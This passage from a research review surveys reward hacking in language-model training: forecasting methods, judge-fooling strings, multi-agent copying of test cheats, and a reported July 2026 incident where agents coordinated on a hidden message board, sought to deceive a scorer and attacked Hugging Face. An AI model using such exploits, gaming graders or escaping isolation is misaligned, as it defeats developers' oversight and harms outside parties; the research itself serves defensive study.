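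Even so, the first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. By step 44, the estimate was 1.2 percent and the measured rate was 6.6 percent, but by then exploits were common enough to count directly. EleutherAI attributes the early failures to the accidental exploits described earlier, which the method missed because its openings started the model thinking about an exploit.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases where the exploit rate later exceeded 10 percent from the ten where it did not. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, because only two of the ten came from the model trained on exploits, and the rest came from training on unrelated data. The test also does not show whether the trend would forecast an exploit that becomes more frequent because it is rewarded, since the models learned by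 supervised fine-tuning.

### Signs that come before frequent exploitation

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looked for warning signs in what a model can explain about its tests. The paper calls this capability PRIME, after its title. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems with the same three loopholes MacDiarmid and colleagues used: an object that equals everything, an early exit and a conftest.py file.

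At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether it could pass those tests while failing the task. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5.

The model's ability to assess correctness passed the chosen threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict test results at step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at step 103. Exploits reached a sustained 25 percent of answers at about step 164. A combined score, the share of known exploits on which the model did well on all three questions, rose about 40 steps before exploitation did. That lead depends partly on where Beigi and colleagues set the two thresholds, although they report the same order with nearby values.

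The score also provides information that a simple count of exploits does not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of answers were exploits, the exploit rate 20 steps later averaged 37 percent for those with a high score and 5 percent for those with a low score.

These signs appeared before the model exploited the tests frequently, but not before the first exploits. In an example from step 40, the model returned an object that equals everything and seemed to think this was correct. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Reward could therefore have been strengthening the exploit well before the model could explain it, which may partly account for the rising score.

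There is some evidence that the measured abilities also contribute to exploitation. When Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with all three, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 61 to 59 percent. Removing them also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, so the effect was not limited to exploits.

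Beigi and colleagues also tested what happens when the loopholes close after the exploit has spread. At about step 180, when 40 percent of answers were exploits, they began using a complete set of tests to reward the model. Exploits fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the combined score barely changed. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and exploits rose back to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they closed only two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one.

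### The need for a known loophole

All of these methods start from a loophole that someone has already identified. SimHack needs a program that recognises the exploit. It also needs real training runs, on the same set of problems, in which the exploit spread. EleutherAI needed sample exploits to fine-tune the copy that wrote its openings. Beigi and colleagues needed a fixed set of exploits to ask about and a more reliable set of tests to identify them.

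Developers who know a loophole this well can often close it or penalise its use. In *Steering RL Training*, penalising every exploit kept the exploit rate near zero, the same as in training without the loophole. Excluding exploits from the updates without penalising them let the rate rise to 0.9 percent. But these results relied on a perfect detector. Deng and colleagues argue that loopholes become harder to close as environments grow more complex, and that penalties can teach a model to hide its exploits from the detector. In such cases, a forecast could help developers choose a safer training recipe or decide when to stop training.

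They tested SimHack on new model sizes, orderings and settings, but always on the same pool of LeetCode problems. Forecasting a different kind of exploit would be a harder test. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes one candidate, a medical chat environment in which Qwen3-4B earns reward by telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

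An unidentified exploit could also distort the forecast. SimHack labels an answer correct if it passes the full tests and does not match a known exploit. If a model found a new way to pass the full tests without solving the problem, SimHack would label those answers correct and could forecast a later onset while exploitation was spreading.

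## Flaws in language-model judges: forecasting which one is found first

SimHack treats all exploits as one category and forecasts when it will become common. A training environment may have several flaws, and a developer who can fix only some needs to know which one the model will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, three researchers at Columbia University try to forecast this for judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers.

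### Judges that accept empty answers

Many developers grade mathematical answers with a program that compares them with a reference answer by fixed rules. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct ones in unexpected formats. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that these programs rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average. A language-model judge can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, but it may also accept an answer with no mathematics in it.

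Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this flaw when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. They tested ten such strings on a range of judges. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" about 60 to 90 percent of the time, and GPT-4o accepted a single colon up to 35 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 were much harder to fool, and on a set of questions from many subjects, neither accepted any of the strings more than about 4 percent of the time.

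A policy can probably find "Thought process:" by chance fairly easily, because models often begin an honest solution with a phrase like that, and the policy only has to stop there. It cannot inspect the judge, so it learns to stop early from the reward.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model to make it a more accurate judge, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. After about 450 training iterations, the policy began answering with a single "{" or with long runs of gibberish. The judge's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a separate check, marked fewer and fewer answers correct. The original DeepSeek model also accepted many bad answers in tests, but a policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. The researchers suggest that their policy was not strong enough to do so.

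The Columbia team's measurements point to a simpler explanation. They counted how often each judge accepted particular strings as the answer to 471 mathematics problems:

| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (the original model) | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (the fine-tuned judge) | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
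| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" nearly five times as often as the original did. Huang and colleagues averaged their results over many strings of symbols, which obscured most of this difference. The average acceptance rate was 24 percent for the original and 30 percent for the fine-tuned judge. The fine-tuned judge was also better at grading ordinary answers, so a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how exploitable it is.

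xVerify's rates may be low because it gives a verdict directly, whereas most of the other judges write out some reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading answer can steer this reasoning towards the wrong verdict. They also trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify and saw no exploitation.

### Exposure

The Columbia team predicts that the policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, where a pattern is a type of bad answer, such as a lone symbol. For each pattern,

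exposure = N × p × f.

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the policy's propensity to produce the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of answers with the pattern that it accepts. Exposure is the product of the three, which is the number of rewarded exploits expected per step at the start of training.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. It produces pattern A in 1.5 percent of them, and the judge accepts A 60 percent of the time. The exposure of A, meaning the expected number of accepted answers per step, is 256 × 0.015 × 0.60, or about 2.3. The policy produces pattern B in only 0.3 percent of answers, but the judge accepts it 95 percent of the time, so its exposure is about 0.73. B is the judge's worse flaw, but A earns rewards about three times as often, so training should amplify A first. Banning A leaves the flaw behind B in place, so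 B becomes the most likely exploit, although its lower exposure should delay it.

### Varying propensity without changing the judge

The team could not test this on an ordinary policy because the one they used, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of their 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the policy would earn fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from these patterns.

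They therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns more often. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some of them with strings such as "{", random characters, a fake system message or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They divided the 14 patterns into three groups, and each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, depending on its group. They rotated these percentages among the groups to create three starting policies, so that each pattern appeared at all three levels. Each judge's false-positive rates stayed the same, which separates the effect of propensity from the effect of the judge.

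The team sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy at each level of difficulty to measure the propensities, and recorded every exposure before training. They then carried out 36 main runs of 300 GRPO steps:

- 24 runs with four judges, on easy and hard problems, with each of the three starting policies
- 9 runs with three other judges, on hard problems only
- 3 runs with a policy that had been fine-tuned without any of the patterns

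The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest value on neither factor.

These 12 confirmations are not independent, because the runs share three starting policies and therefore three sets of propensities. The false-positive rate alone predicted which patterns the policy would exploit at all nearly as well as exposure did. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7 percent of the time. Exposure is better mainly at predicting which of several accepted patterns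 the policy will find first.

### Six runs with two patterns each

Replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with exploits is far from ordinary practice. In each of six further runs, the team used only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. This is closer to the 1.2 percent of exploits in Countdown-Code's fine-tuning data, which was enough for some models. Each run had its own starting policy. The team chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure than the other but was weaker on either propensity or false-positive rate.

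| Judge | Pattern with higher exposure | Other pattern | Predicted first onset | Actual first onset | Onset of the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of expert analysis (3.33) | Claim of a proof (1.35) | Step 82 | Step 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of expert analysis (3.37) | Claim of a proof (0.89) | Step 81 | Step 50 | Step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | Step 62 | Step 40 | Step 50 |
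| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | Step 59 | Step 40 | Step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof (3.23) | Fake system message (1.43) | Step 84 | Step 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof (3.66) | Fake system message (1.55) | Step 74 | Step 50 | None |

The pattern with the higher exposure was found first in all six runs. The judge accepted the other pattern more often in the first four runs, and the policy produced it more often in the last two.

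### Onset and exposure

If exploitation takes off after a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits, a pattern that earns rewards twice as fast should take off in half the time. The main runs came close to this. The team's fitted curve is approximately t = 281/x^1.03, where x is the exposure and t is the step at which exploitation takes off. The number of rewarded exploits before that step varied from 234 to 804, so the curve gives a range rather than an exact step.

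For the invented patterns, the curve predicts that A would take off at about step 119, with a 90 percent range of roughly 64 to 222. B would take about 389 steps, so a 300-step test with A banned would probably end before B took off.

All six onsets in the table fell within their predicted ranges, but each came early, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step. The policies in those runs needed a similar number of rewarded exploits but collected them faster once training began. Exposure measures only the starting rate, and how fast that rate grows can differ between starting policies.

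### Why exploitation needed hard problems

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. It had originally solved these once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, it exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and on neither set in the other five.

GRPO's advantage formula helps to explain this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group and gives each accepted answer a reward of 1. The mean reward is q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Each accepted answer therefore has the advantage

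A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

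That difference alone seems too small to explain the result. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and were never exploited. Dividing 9.4 by 2.6 gives 3.6, which is still well above 1.92, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs.

The rejected exploits account for more of the difference. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. The judge accepts the invented pattern A 60 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 21 percent on hard problems and about 64 percent on easy ones. On easy problems, training would therefore tend to discourage A, while pattern B, accepted 95 percent of the time, would still gain. Exposure would then predict the wrong pattern, because it counts only accepted exploits.

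The team also tried a score that corrects for this by replacing f with (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the judge's average acceptance rate before training. It gave the same winners in the main runs and separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for exposure. The improvement came mainly from the easy problems.

The two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty. The gap in acceptance rates remained when the team looked at problems from a single source, but they did not repeat the training with that restriction.

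### Exploits that can accompany a good answer

Easy tasks do not always protect against exploitation. In Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words, the word "silver" appeared in half the responses after 47 steps when the visible task was so easy that the model already had full marks, and after 58 steps when the model could still improve at it.

The difference probably comes from how the reward works. A model can follow its writing instructions and also mention the secret word, "silver", and earn reward for both. Once every response gets full marks on the visible task, only the secret word makes one response score higher than another. A model that answers "{" gives up the chance to solve the problem, so its exploit competes directly with correct answers.

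The overlap between an exploit and good work can also affect how soon a model starts using the exploit. In their study of rubric-based training, Wang and colleagues gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They then calculated the ratio of the odds of the feature appearing in good answers to the odds in poor ones during the first 60 steps. On an instruction-following task, the ratio was 1.09 for favoured words, where exploitation began at step 116; 0.86 for a favoured format, where it began at step 301; and 0.53 for self-praise, where it began at step 478.

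When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it through the reward for those answers as well as through its own bonus. Exposure doesn't include this extra growth. The omission matters little for a lone bracket, which almost never accompanies a correct answer, but it could matter for flattery or excessive length. Wang and colleagues saw no exploitation in two of their eight combinations of task and bias, and suggest that the favoured behaviour was too rare on those tasks.

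### Banning one pattern

To simulate a patch, the Columbia team repeated four of the main runs on hard problems with one pattern banned. A program rejected every answer of that type, regardless of the judge's verdict. The team recorded new predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

In two runs, they banned the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited without the ban, so fixing the judge's worst flaw had blocked an exploit that the policy would not have found first.

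In the other two, they banned the pattern that had originally come first. The policy began exploiting a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later. With the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge, this was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the prediction from exposure was wrong. It was a fake system message, but the policy first used a claim of expert analysis, which ranked third by exposure. The judge accepted the fake system message 30 percent of the time and ordinary answers 26 percent of the time, so the policy had little to gain from the message.

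The false-positive rate predicted none of the four winners, but this is weaker evidence against it than four independent failures would be. The team chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners, so the false-positive rate had to be wrong whenever exposure was right. Only in the fourth run did it have a separate chance to be right.

The bans had a much smaller effect than banning A would have in the invented example, because the real policies had several patterns with similar exposures. In the fourth run, the pattern that won had an exposure of 2.04, and another that the judge accepted more often had 2.15. A developer can therefore estimate a patch's effect from the exposures of the patterns that remain. As with the benchmark repairs, the effect will be small if another route is nearly as easy.

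### When another exploit takes over

Exposure predicts which pattern comes first, but another pattern may replace it. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the one with lower exposure (only 0.89 to 1.46 before training) took off later and had replaced the first by step 300. In three other runs, two of the main ones and one with a ban, a second pattern also took off. In all six runs where a second pattern took off, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one.

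The same comparison within groups explains why. At first, most answers are honest attempts at hard problems, and the judge accepts few of them. Almost any pattern the judge accepts does better than average, so the pattern that earns rewards most often spreads fastest. As it spreads, the average acceptance rate rises towards that pattern's rate. In the invented example, once A fills most of each group, the judge accepts about 60 percent of all answers. A is then no better than average and spreads little further, but B, which the judge accepts 95 percent of the time, continues to spread.

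B can take over only if the policy still produces it. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the claim of a proof 90 percent of the time and the claim of expert analysis 61 percent of the time. But the policy stopped producing the claim of a proof before the higher acceptance rate could make it more common, so the claim of expert analysis kept its lead.

Low exposure therefore doesn't make a pattern safe. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but three such patterns took over in the later runs. A developer who stops training at the first exploit mainly needs to know which pattern comes first, but one who patches the judge and continues training also needs to watch for patterns with high false-positive rates, even if the policy rarely produces them at first.

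### How far the results extend

All the evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The patterns are short strings of known types, which a program can recognise and count. A coding agent's exploit may involve reading a script, editing a file and hiding the result, with many variations at each step. The propensity of such an exploit would be much harder to measure, and there may be no fixed false-positive rate to multiply it by.

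Another limitation is that the propensities were unusually high. None of the three runs without added patterns led to exploitation. This supports the idea that propensity matters, but it leaves the forecast untested on a policy that finds a flaw by itself. Policies did so in experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and measuring exposure before runs like those would be a more realistic test.

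Such a test would need many more samples. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, its propensity could still be as high as 0.075 percent, which allows an exposure of up to 0.19. Extending the fitted curve to that exposure suggests an onset after roughly 1,600 steps. The Columbia team could therefore ignore such patterns in a 300-step run, but a developer planning a longer run would need to account for them. EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely rare exploits were without waiting for them to appear, but its estimates were too inaccurate to replace the extra samples.

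### Exposure and SimHack

In the Columbia study, Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial rate of exploitation does not reliably bring an earlier onset, which may seem to conflict with SimHack. The two studies may differ because they make different comparisons, though neither tests this explanation. SimHack uses exposure to rank patterns that compete within one training recipe, with the same problems, learning rate and judge. Deng and colleagues compared different recipes, and differences in those conditions can outweigh a difference in the initial rate.

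The Columbia data offer some support for this. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare on easy problems, while one with an exposure of 1.92 became common on hard ones. Exposure therefore would not have ranked those two recipes correctly, even though it ranked the patterns well within each hard run. The early onsets in the two-pattern runs also suggest that the relation between exposure and time changes with the starting policy.

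Deng and colleagues saw early onset when training started with easy problems. That result is compatible too, although the Columbia policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which this ordering leaves until last.

Combining the two methods might help to predict takeovers. SimHack can handle more than three categories of answer, so a developer could give each pattern its own category. The simulation would then track how one pattern's growth changes the advantage of the others, which a single measurement before training cannot do. It would need data from training runs in which several patterns had spread, to estimate how they affect one another.

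## Exploits passed from one agent to another

Forecasts of when reward hacking starts, such as SimHack's, follow a single model as training rewards its own attempts. Agents that work in teams also read one another's code and messages, so an agent can use an exploit it never searched for. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how readily this happens in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six frontier models, but four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

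### A shared record of submissions

Each agent received one of *ImpossibleBench*'s programming problems with a single faulty test. The instructions again banned cheating on the tests and told the agent to stop if it could not complete the task. The agent could read and write files, run the visible tests and submit its code.

In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared file containing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so the file showed honest work as rejected and successful cheats as accepted.

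Vaid put gpt-5.6-luna in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone in an earlier experiment. Once an accepted cheat was on the record, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap may come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too.

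Planted records give a cleaner comparison. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the cheating rate rose from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Technique and tolerance

An agent that sees an accepted cheat can learn how to pass the faulty test and also that the system tolerates doing so. Several of Vaid's experiments help to separate the two. These figures are all for gpt-5.6-luna:

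| What the agent saw | Example of the cheat | Sign of approval | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty team record | No | No | 6% |
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | No | Yes | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such sentence | Yes | No | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, then a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | Yes | Withdrawn | 68% |
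| An accepted cheat, with the label and the sentence | Yes | Yes | 96% |

The second row shows the effect of tolerance by itself. Those agents worked alone and had nothing to copy, but one sentence about acceptance made many of them cheat, so they must already have known how to write a special case. The same sentence appeared in the team instructions, and Vaid attributes the high first-round rate to it.

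The third row comes closest to isolating the effect of the technique, although a teammate's cheat also shows that somebody on the team broke the rule. In Vaid's first experiment, agents worked alone and saw a working cheat in an anonymous snippet. The number that cheated rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference, which fits poorly with the idea that approval drives copying. The code itself may have mattered more in that experiment. In another experiment, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

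Agents may also copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance makes the faulty test look correct. When Vaid noted in the record that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. The record still showed that the cheat had been accepted, so permission alone can't explain all the copying by the first two models.

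Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. The label was a weak deterrent because honest code received the same label, and any agent could run the visible tests to see that the cheat passed. Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that saw the results went on to cheat. But Vaid reports no comparable group that saw an empty record. Since 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round of the team experiment, seeing the rejected cheats may have had little effect. The 68 percent after the audit is better evidence that agents can still learn from a rejected exploit.

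### A new problem and a larger network

Some of the effect carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39 percent compared with 32 percent. The full conversation still contained the accepted cheat and the agent's own answer, so agents that continued in it may have repeated an exploit they remembered, much as the Wordle players did.

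Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the other agents. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the overall cheating rate rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

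The planted cheater cannot account for most of that initial 11 percent. Each network had 191 live agents, and at most six of them, or 3 percent, could see the cheater's code. Repeated failure may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. The spread also depended on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater.

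### Less familiar exploits

Writing a special case for a test is easy, so Vaid's agents had little technique to learn. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied two exploits that require more knowledge, the early exit and the conftest.py file. They trained small open models, first on synthetic documents about the testing environment and then with reinforcement learning, until the models used these exploits. They then gave other models the trained models' passing code from different tasks as reference material.

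When given ten references from a model that favoured the conftest.py file, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 85 percent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 percent, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. References that mostly used the early exit had less effect, and Opus 4.7's rate with them was 19 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conftest.py file looks like ordinary test code that a programmer might reuse, whereas a bare exit command has no obvious purpose in a solution.

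They also passed code along chains of agents that had not learned the exploits in training. Each agent used passing submissions from the one before it. A simplified version of their analysis shows when an exploit will spread. Suppose a small share x of the passing submissions are exploits, and each agent sees k submissions. The chance that it sees one exploit is about kx. If it copies that exploit with probability θ, and honest attempts pass with probability u, the share of exploits at the next step is

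x′ ≈ (kθ/u)x.

The exploit spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five references and a copying probability of 0.1, kθ/u is about 0.6 when 80 percent of honest attempts pass, and 2.5 when only 20 percent do. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks several chains kept using them after the original agent had left. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains that began with the early exit, exploits became more common, and the justifications for them in the code became more persuasive.

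### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and records for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag, as in Cybench. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation.

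About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents were working on tasks with no honest solution, as in *ImpossibleBench*. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. These agents also had large budgets for finding another way to succeed.

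Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents found within four hours a general way to produce the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would also read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, which was also the most common reason they gave for joining the attack.

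OpenAI's report emphasises a different motive, finding solutions to the tasks. Both motives appear in the records, but many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so finding a solution would have been less useful to them than understanding the scorer. Agents had used the message board to spread both the exploit and the fear of a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented. Without that check, the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

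Shared findings led more agents to join the attack. On 11 July, one agent confirmed a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The proportion of active agents taking part then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Sharing also allowed experiments that no agent could complete alone. An agent's run ends when it submits, so it cannot watch what the scorer does next. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather this information for the others.

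Unlike Vaid's experiments, the incident does not separate the spread of a technique from the spread of tolerance for using it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they received requests from other agents and may have treated those requests as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to the message board. There was no comparison group that received the findings without the requests.

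The investigators' estimates are approximate. They had six days to examine about 1,300 very long records and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors, and other instances of it had taken part in the attack.

### A slow first discovery and fast copies

When agents share what they find, only one of them has to find an exploit. If an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Once that agent posts the method, the others only need to read it and be willing to use it.

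The history of the message board fits this pattern. According to OpenAI, an agent left a note asking for a missing file on 12 May, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. The notes gradually became a message board. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the service, which erased the old messages. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied began running late on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages again by the next afternoon. Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

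The rate at which isolated agents find an exploit can therefore greatly understate how many agents in a team will use it. A low rate still matters if it delays the first discovery, but once one agent has found the exploit, the rate no longer predicts how soon a second agent will learn it.

### Erasing records and replacing weights

While a loophole remains open, stopping an exploit from spreading requires dealing with the record left by earlier agents. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would help. Warnings can work if they come before the system accepts a cheat. With one unlabelled cheat on the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. A reviewer can also stop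 exploits before delivery, although Hu and colleagues found that reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

Copying a trained model's weights also spreads an exploit, because every copy starts with the same propensity without reading anything. Erasing a message board does not change that propensity. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, and believes this made a new board more likely. That may be why the board returned so quickly after the repair.

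Copying a model's weights can also pass on an exploit when showing examples of it does not. Hu and colleagues trained models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to use exploits. When they showed the trained Qwen model's code to a copy without that training, the copy used an exploit in less than 1 percent of submissions. But copying weights does not pass on what an agent discovers during a test, because its weights don't change during the test. A written record can pass such a discovery to a different model.

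On 19 July, agents at OpenAI running on another internal model found files left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI later locked away the research model's weights and stopped work on models derived from it. Those steps remove the learned habit, but they would not have stopped the 19 July agents, which needed only the leftover files.
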